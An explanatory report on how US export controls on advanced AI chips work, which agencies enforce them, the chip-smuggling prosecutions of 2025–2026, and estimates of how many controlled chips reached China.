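# Enforcing US export controls on AI chips across government agencies: what a national security programme would need

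## What the chip rules require and which agencies enforce them

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The restrictions mainly target China. They form part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern trade in goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the EAR, decides licence applications and investigates violations. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS relies on other agencies for much of what an investigation needs, including the power to prosecute.

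The government introduced the first controls aimed specifically at AI chips in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly since. It can revise them quickly because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments before a rule takes effect. BIS released one major revision on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. Whether a shipment broke the law therefore depends on the rules in force when it was shipped.

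### How the rules follow a chip abroad

The EAR apply to many AI chips that never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, and firms in several countries assemble them into servers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover everything inside the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled US content (usually 25 per cent of the value, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries), and certain foreign goods that are the "direct product" of US technology or software. The last category matters most here because nearly every advanced chip is made with American software and equipment. A chip covered this way is still covered after it is built into a server.

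The regulations cover three kinds of movement. Sending a server from California to Singapore is an export. Sending it on from Singapore to Malaysia is a re-export, and handing it from one Malaysian company to another is an in-country transfer. Each step can need its own licence, and a foreign reseller that has never dealt with BIS may have to get it.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Whether it needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it, so an investigator may have to establish all four. A licence permits a particular transaction, usually with conditions. BIS circulates applications to the State, Defense and Energy Departments and judges them under a published policy. An applicant facing a "presumption of denial" should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" means the outcome is open.

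The Entity List names foreign parties that may not receive controlled items without a licence, and BIS usually reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Its weakness is that it covers only the parties it names. In September 2025 BIS extended it to any company at least half owned by listed parties, but then suspended that extension for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). PRIA's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech*, a page on a site that tracks regulations, gives 10 January 2027 as the suspension's new end date. For now, a listed company's subsidiary is not covered unless it is also listed. This gap matters less for AI chips than for most goods, because a separate rule applies based on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

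### What counts as a controlled chip

The definition rests mainly on a number called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of "multiply-accumulate" steps, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. These steps make up most of the computation in AI models. The formula multiplies this rate by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. It also multiplies by the bit length to make results comparable across levels of precision. Many chips run 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so without this adjustment the same chip would look about twice as powerful in 8-bit mode.

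Nvidia's H100 is the chip usually used for comparison. Its main server version performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, excluding a speed-up for data that contain many zeros. That figure already includes the factor of 2 in the TPP formula, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

A chip falls into the most tightly controlled class, 3A090.a, if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" (TPP divided by the area of the silicon) is at least 5.92. The density test stops manufacturers from avoiding the rule by selling the same computing power as several smaller chips. A second class, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker or less dense chips. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, are outside both classes if their TPP is under 4,800.

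### The rules in December 2026

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would deny any application to send H100-class chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed that to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips that qualify include AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory.

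To meet the conditions, the exporter has to certify that the exports will not delay American customers' orders and that it will ship no more than half as much of the product to China and Macau as to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from the shipment. The Chinese buyer has to describe its physical security and its checks on customers, and the application has to list remote users connected with China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year, few enough for officials to review each one properly.

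The easing covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Re-exports from third countries still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. Licensed chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States first, where they face a 25 per cent import tariff. According to Mondaq (2026), the tariff in effect carries out President Trump's statement that a quarter of H200 sales to China would go to the US government. The detour helps enforcement by giving border officers a chance to see legal shipments. But the easing also makes violations harder to prove, because anyone who finds an H200 in a Chinese data centre now has to check whether it was licensed.

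The second piece clarifies an older licence requirement. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They need one to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, just as they do to supply its parent in Shanghai. In January 2025 the Biden administration folded this requirement into a much broader worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. Exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that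 it did. However, the guidance let bona fide data centre operators go on using and servicing chips they already had, until further notice.

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in someone else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this business with the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, to try to close this route.

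Under it, a supplier needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to or for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or roughly 95 servers of eight chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate of about 750. Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold as chips improve. It takes 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4,800, but about 570 with a TPP of 21,000, the limit in the January rule.

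The rule counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot get under the threshold by splitting capacity between sites that work as a single pool. But a Chinese company that rents smaller amounts from several unconnected operators appears to stay outside this control. The rule also exempts computing used only to recommend products or content to consumers, if someone files a report with BIS.

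"Knowledge" is broader here than in ordinary speech. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the exporter must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knew.

The control can also apply long after chips are delivered. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a foreign data centre later starts using its chips for restricted customers, the owner or operator needs authorisation at that point. Centres that already served such customers when the rule came out have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. So a chip can sit in the same rack in Johor for three years and become part of a violation when a new tenant signs a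 contract. Counting the chips will not reveal this, because the evidence is in customer contracts, ownership records and usage logs, most of which are held privately abroad.

The same rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to, or transfer them within, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the parties file monthly reports giving the product, quantity, destination and end users. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight also list a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only pre-approved parties. That exception came from a July 2026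 decision by Commerce to let the Emirati government and certain companies receive advanced chips without a licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates* page.

The November rule also addresses chips without an American brand. A Chinese company could design its own processor and order it from a foreign factory through a front company. Factories and packaging firms already had to presume that many advanced chips were controlled, and the rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer lacks BIS approval or authorisation. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

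The provisions on remote access have a less certain legal basis than the controls on shipping. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. It now maintains that the 2023 controls on chips "for an entity" in China already covered chips bought on that entity's behalf, and chips in a data centre where such an entity is the sole or main remote user. It invites companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. I expect BIS would have more trouble persuading a court that the controls applied to rentals before November 2026 than to later ones.

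### Who enforces them

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer suspected of diverting chips, shows how work passes between agencies. By the government's account, which MeriTalk reported in November 2026, Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited the company with Singaporean officials the next month. The Justice Department later took over the lead on the criminal investigation.

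BIS hands criminal cases to the Justice Department because only Justice can bring criminal charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison. BIS can impose civil penalties itself, up to twice the value of a transaction. Agencies also share cases from the start. BIS agents and Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, jointly investigated Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. The company agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments to China.

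| Agency | What it contributes | Main legal power | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS Export Enforcement (Commerce) | Licence records, special agents, end-use checks abroad, civil penalties, orders barring a party from US exports | Export Control Reform Act | Prosecutors; a standing force at the ports |
| National Security Division and US attorneys (Justice) | Criminal charges, grand juries, applications for warrants, forfeiture | Criminal provisions of the same Act; laws on smuggling, conspiracy and false statements | Its own licence records and inspectors |
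| FBI (Justice) | Criminal and counterintelligence investigations, informants, court-approved surveillance | General federal investigative powers; foreign intelligence surveillance law | Control over licences |
| Homeland Security Investigations | Smuggling investigations, undercover work, attachés abroad | Customs and smuggling laws | Control over licences |
| Customs and Border Protection (Homeland Security) | Export declarations; inspection, detention and seizure of cargo | Customs laws, including border search powers | Sight of goods that never cross the US border |
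| Treasury | Sanctions and asset freezes; banks' reports of suspicious payments | International Emergency Economic Powers Act; Bank Secrecy Act | Power to license chips under the EAR |
| State | Views on licences, access to host governments, diplomatic pressure | Foreign affairs powers; a formal role in licence review | Power to punish violations of the EAR |
| Defense | Technical and military judgement on licence applications | A formal role in licence review | Power to issue or enforce EAR licences |
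| Intelligence agencies | Leads from intercepted communications, human sources and imagery | National Security Act of 1947 and presidential orders | Powers of arrest; evidence they can readily show in court |

The State Department licenses weapons exports under separate regulations, and Treasury administers embargoes and sanctions. These systems can overlap, so a chip sale to a sanctioned buyer may give both BIS and Treasury a case.

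Suppose a plant in Taiwan builds servers for a Malaysian company, which sends them on to Shenzhen. BIS can look up whether anyone had a licence. Customs and Border Protection may have no record of the servers, since they never passed through an American port. If the payment went through a bank in New York, the Treasury may have a report on it. An intelligence agency may have recorded the broker arranging the onward shipment, but may refuse to let prosecutors use the recording because that could expose how it was made. Each agency can have accurate and useful information but not enough to act on, because no single agency has all of the licence data, border powers, prosecutors and intelligence.

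## How chips are diverted and how many reach China

An AI chip can pass through five companies before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs the chip and sells it to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. The builder may sell the finished server directly to a data centre, or to a distributor, which supplies a reseller that finds the customer. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a few large distributors, including TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, supply many small resellers around the world.

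The companies at the top of the supply chain lose track of a chip when a reseller sells it on. They are not liable for what happens next unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert it. Officials can lose track of it at the US border, because they rely on an export declaration filled in by the exporter or its freight forwarder (a firm that arranges transport for others). If the chip then moves from one foreign country to another, it does not pass through an American port. Even if it is delivered to a real data centre, officials may not know whether it stays there. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, BIS's records show how many chips exporters have shipped, not how many are in the building now, and its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs.

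Smugglers appear to have used all of these gaps. The best evidence comes from three prosecutions, though much of it is still allegation. Two of the nine people charged have pleaded guilty.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The first guilty plea came from Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the Justice Department's December 2025 press release, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them.

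The $160 million includes chips that never left the United States. Prosecutors said agents had kept about $100 million of goods from going overseas, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Hsu had agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips, and about 1,776 are believed to have reached China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research institute Epoch AI, takes the latter figure from the plea agreement.

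The Wire China, a news magazine, reconstructed the purchases from court papers. Hsu first bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that hold up to eight chips each, from Lenovo for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A logistics company collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Hong Kong via Singapore. For his next order, worth $55.6 million, Hsu named a Thai AI company as the user. BIS agents stopped the first part of that order in Atlanta in February 2025.

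Hsu then switched to warehouses around New York. According to BIS special agent Christopher O'Neill's (2025) *Criminal Complaint* against Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman, agents found that workers whom Gong had allegedly hired there were covering Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. Export declarations described the goods as "adapters" that needed no licence, left the classification number blank and gave the destination as an air freight facility near Toronto airport. The Colorado address of the American company named as the exporter was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company.

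A person led agents to the warehouse, although the government's export system already held two months of these declarations. On 10 May 2025 agents received information about pallets of Nvidia chips in New Jersey. Two days later an undercover agent asked a worker, in Mandarin, why he was changing the labels, and he answered that it was for "export purposes". BIS removed the goods the next day, and agents recovered more than $30 million worth in all. Some of the paperwork named a seller in Massachusetts and a buyer in Australia, so Hsu was probably not the network's only supplier.

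The smugglers thought thieves had taken the chips. According to The Wire China, someone connected with the Hong Kong buyer offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom. Prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, organised a team to inspect the chips before payment. The money went to an account the government controlled. When the smugglers came back with three lorries, agents detained the goods again.

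Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. Their case has become harder to try because President Trump announced, hours after the Justice Department revealed the charges, that Nvidia could sell H200s to vetted Chinese customers. Prosecutors answer that nobody had a licence for these exports in 2025. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* reports that the judge postponed the trial indefinitely. He had also ordered the government to hand over internal White House communications on China policy, but withdrew that order in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

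### The Super Micro indictment

The Super Micro charges involve about fifteen times as much money, and the alleged scheme began inside a manufacturer. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced the charges on 19 March 2026. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor who acted as a broker. Super Micro is not a defendant.

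Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia, called "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers that neither man could legally sell to China. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, allegedly went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm there allegedly put them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

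Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of them ended up in China, partly on the grounds that Company-1 had no room to store or use so many. More specifically, they say $510 million of the servers went there within about three weeks in April and May 2025. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion purchase as the amount smuggled.

In December 2025, a Commerce Department officer asked to see the servers. Prosecutors allege that Sun helped set out dummy servers and lied to the officer about equipment that had already gone to China, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Workers had used hair dryers to remove the serial numbers from the real machines and put them on the dummies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI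 chips to China*.

Less is public about how investigators found the scheme. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment. Prosecutors have since built much of their case on the defendants' messages, some of which Fortune (2026) describes. One executive sent Liaw a news story about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote that he was "very concerned". Liaw reassured him and kept asking about orders. In August 2025, a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of more arrests, and he replied with sobbing-face emojis. If the messages are genuine and complete, Liaw knew that the government was prosecuting people for smuggling chips and carried on, which suggests that a few well-publicised cases may not deter others.

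Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, and his sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). The court moved his trial to March 2027 after Super Micro received a subpoena (MLex, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang is a fugitive. Singapore is also investigating, and its Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation. Super Micro disputes this (Mint, *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*).

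### The Thai orders

Six days after the Super Micro announcement, the Justice Department announced charges against Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta over two orders that both fell through (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*). In October 2023 English, claiming to act for a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware company for about $170 million. Six hundred of the servers contained controlled chips. He signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the price.

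Then he asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly into an email about its compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chip's manufacturer could not confirm the Thai customer, so the sale collapsed. In April 2024 English asked the same seller for 500 servers, using the name of a different Thai company. He signed another certificate, but that order also failed.

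Nvidia said the case shows its checks work, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. They did work here, but Hsu's false story got past Lenovo, and English could try again within months because he had lost so little in the failed attempt. The Justice Department has not said how it learned of the orders, and it brought charges two years after the first order collapsed. Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and the other two surrendered three days later. No court has tested the charges against the three.

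At the time of these schemes, exporters could generally ship such servers to Thailand, Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, so smugglers needed only a false customer there. The November 2026 rule closes that option for many sellers, but it does not cover Canada, where the relabelled chips went. A licence requirement for chips also does little to stop shipments declared as "adapters".

### Estimating the total

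Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The study uses two methods, one working forward from known cases of diversion and the other working back from the black market inside China. Both use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to see how widely the totals spread.

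The first method starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed, such as the Thai orders. The remaining allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of that total. The Super Micro case contributes 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, contributes 111,000, based on chips that it imported but Nvidia did not find at its sites. Apart from Sun's guilty plea, no court has ruled on either case.

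The estimate also depends on the conversion into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that half of the roughly 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case were B200s, a newer model that it counts as about two and a half H100s. If all the chips had been H100s, the total would have been only about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

The simulation then lowers the total from the listed cases, because allegations may be false or exaggerated and some diverted chips may not have reached China. For the Super Micro case, it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. The study puts the share detected at between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, although one of its notes gives the upper figure as 60. These estimates draw on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where about 25 and 33 per cent of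 offences, respectively, are detected. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than drug smuggling, since catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments.

The allowance for undetected smuggling affects the first method's result more than anything else. The method's median is about 530,000, which implies a discounted list of roughly 130,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent. The same list would imply a total of about 160,000 if investigators and journalists detected 80 per cent of smuggling, and 1.3 million if they detected 10 per cent. Nobody has measured the true detection rate for chip smuggling.

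The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to have restricted chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. It generally assumes that each seller moves 204 to 12,000 chips a year, but allows for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the US restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It also adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling instead of using these sellers. The median estimate is about 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

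Epoch AI averages the two methods, giving more weight to the one based on cases. The averaged estimate has a narrower range than either method alone. That would be justified if the methods' errors were unrelated, but both methods rely heavily on the same investigative reporting and share several cases. If reporters have missed a large part of the trade, both estimates could be too low. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000. This is slightly too strong, because its own range leaves about a one in twenty chance that the total is below 290,000.

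Epoch AI estimates that the documented cases equal about a quarter of the computing power that China imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic supply of around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up a fifth of China's total computing power at the low end of the range, a third at the median and well over half at the high end.

### The CNAS estimate

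In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's headline figure of 660,000 is higher mostly because it also covers 2025 and counts H100-equivalents rather than individual chips.

Epoch AI converted both estimates to the same units. It also included a third estimate by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, who extended the CNAS work to 2025. Ranges are in brackets.

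| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |

Epoch AI's and CNAS's chip counts for 2024 are close. Their estimates of computing power differ more because Epoch AI assumes that H100s and H200s made up about 83 per cent of that year's smuggled chips, compared with 67 per cent in the CNAS work, which includes more of the older and weaker A100s. Between 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI's chip count rises by about two thirds, while its estimate of computing power triples because smugglers moved to newer models.

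The three estimates for 2024 are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would otherwise be. Epoch AI took its model of the Chinese black market largely from CNAS, including the range for sales per dealer, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS total. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates share the error.

### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

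These figures all exclude computing power that Chinese companies use outside China. Epoch AI leaves out rented computing because, when it published in April 2026, renting from a foreign data centre was generally legal. The November 2026 rule has since restricted large rentals, though apparently not small ones.

A Chinese company can also own a data centre abroad through a subsidiary. The subsidiary may have bought its chips lawfully, either with a licence or before suppliers needed one. But if a supplier sold to it without a required licence, the sale was a violation even though the chips are at the location listed in the paperwork.

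These arrangements call for different enforcement work. To stop smuggling, agents have to find the hardware and the people moving it. For illegal sales to subsidiaries and for large rentals, they need ownership records, contracts and usage logs. A chip that reports its location could expose a smuggler, but it would not show that a firm in Beijing is renting a server in Malaysia. If smuggling became too risky and Chinese companies rented more instead, fewer chips would be smuggled, but the companies would have about the same access to computing power.

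### Judging whether enforcement works

More prosecutions could mean that agents have become better at finding smugglers or that smuggling has increased. The estimates cannot be used to distinguish between the two, because they depend on an assumed detection rate. If BIS gained staff and uncovered twice as large a share of a constant flow, the number of known cases would double. An estimate based on the old detection rate would then show that smuggling had doubled, when only enforcement had improved.

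Smuggling cases also surface long after the chips have shipped. In October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors cite an order for 27 H100 servers, worth about $7.6 million, that went to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. If that is true, the Malaysian government had evidence of the diversion long before the arrest.

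Epoch AI's list, compiled six months earlier, does not include the Lui case. At the price of that order, and assuming eight chips per server, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s. That would raise the list's total by only 3 per cent, but other cases from the same years may still be under investigation. Figures for 2026 are likely to stay incomplete until 2028 or later, too late to inform next year's budget.

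Black-market prices are a faster signal of whether enforcement is working. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Better enforcement should raise that premium by making smuggling riskier and more expensive. But the premium also rises when Washington restricts legal sales and falls when it permits more, as Washington did for the H200 in January 2026, so the price alone cannot show what enforcement has achieved.

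A random check would measure the problem more directly. If inspectors picked 300 exported chips at random and found every one where it should be, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent were missing. In practice they would need a larger sample spread over many buyers, because in the known cases thousands of chips disappeared through a single customer. They would also need a list of where every chip is supposed to be now, which BIS's shipment records do not provide.

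## How a suspected violation is investigated and punished

Export investigations usually start from a lead that proves little. In the Gatekeeper case, it was a report of pallets in New Jersey. In others, a seller reports an odd order, or an analyst notices a new company buying more servers than it could house. Before the government can impose a penalty, agents have to establish what the company shipped, who received it and whether anyone had a licence. For a criminal charge, they also have to show what the defendants knew. This can take years, and the government rarely talks about a case before it brings charges, though it made an exception for Megaspeed.

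### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed runs data centres in South-East Asia. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between the company's founding in 2023 and November 2025, which made it the region's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. Senator Cotton's office (2025) wrote to Commerce that October to express alarm about Megaspeed, which the office described as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Commerce had by then been investigating Megaspeed for about a year.

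The Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with Commerce on 17 November that the 2024 investigation began after "proactive monitoring" for diverted semiconductors turned up suspicious activity. The departments have not said what the activity was.

In May 2025 BIS asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. A manufacturer's files are a sensible place to start because American companies must keep export records for five years. If a company refuses to hand them over, BIS can subpoena them without help from a foreign court. Agents may also avoid alerting the suspect this way. The files can show the models, quantities and intermediaries involved, and sometimes serial numbers that agents can compare with the machines on site. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), written by a trade law firm, warns resellers that the government may review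 their transactions through a supplier's records before contacting them.

In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers did an end-use check at the company and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the departments identify as its chief executive. A check like this can reveal missing chips, but it also alerts the company that it is under suspicion, so agents have good reason to collect records from suppliers, banks and shippers first.

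The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. By early December 2026 the government had not announced charges against Megaspeed, which says it complies with all applicable laws. As The Legal 500 points out, the departments have not named the regulations or the items at issue.

Several violations are possible, and each would require different evidence. If chips went to China, investigators would have to trace the machines. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, unlicensed chip sales to the company broke the headquarters rule of November 2023. Megaspeed's official records point to Singapore instead. Liang reports that Swiftdata, a newly incorporated company, became Megaspeed's sole owner that same month, and that one Singaporean is the only listed director of both. The timing of the ownership change proves nothing by itself, but investigators would want to know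 who provided the money and gave the orders. If the chips stayed in place and Chinese customers rented them, the case would depend on BIS's disputed view that its rules already covered some rentals before November 2026.

### Civil and criminal cases

The same shipment can lead to a civil case, a criminal case or both. The two differ most in what the government must prove about the defendant's state of mind.

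| | Civil case | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | BIS | Justice Department |
| Who decides | An administrative law judge, with review inside Commerce, unless the parties settle | A federal court, unless the defendant pleads guilty |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| State of mind | None for a basic violation; knowledge for some charges | Wilfulness |
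| Maximum penalty | About $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater; loss of export privileges | 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation; in some cases a fine of twice the gain; forfeiture |

In a basic civil case, BIS has to show that the EAR covered the item, that the transaction needed a licence and that the company went ahead without one. A company that misread the rules in good faith is still liable, but its good faith should reduce the penalty.

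Prosecutors also have to prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. Direct evidence of this knowledge is rare, so prosecutors rely on signs of concealment, since an exporter who believed a shipment was legal would have little reason to disguise it. Examples include the false labels in the Gatekeeper case and the dummy servers in the Super Micro case.

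The choice between a civil and a criminal case depends partly on the defendant. A large company with American assets can pay a civil penalty, and BIS can settle with it without proving what any one manager knew or intended. A broker who set up shell companies may have no assets to collect and little interest in future export privileges, so the threat of prison matters more. The choice also depends on whether a company cooperated, including whether it reported itself.

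Running criminal and civil cases together is difficult. Secrecy rules limit what prosecutors can share with civil investigators once a grand jury has gathered the evidence. Prosecutors also often ask a civil agency to wait, because its interviews and disclosures could help the defence. A referral to Justice can therefore halt the civil case for a long time. The delay uses up the time available to bring a case, which for both kinds is generally five years from a violation of the EAR. For any violations by Megaspeed in 2023, that period would start to run out in 2028.

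### What BIS can do without a court

BIS can stop shipments before a verdict. Its agents, like customs officers, can detain goods they suspect are leaving the country illegally. Detention is quick, but it only works on goods that officers can physically reach. To keep the goods permanently, the government must go through a forfeiture process in which the owner can object.

BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a new licence requirement for a particular item, destination or customer. BIS does not have to publish a rule or prove wrongdoing first. It used such a letter in April 2025 to stop Nvidia from selling the H20 to China without a licence. A letter about one suspicious customer would bind only the companies that received it, so BIS would have to write to every likely supplier, including resellers it may not know about.

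A temporary denial order reaches further, barring the target from taking part in transactions under the EAR and barring everyone else from supplying it with items that the EAR cover. The assistant secretary for export enforcement can issue one without hearing from the target if BIS shows that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. Because it is public, it also warns the target's other suppliers.

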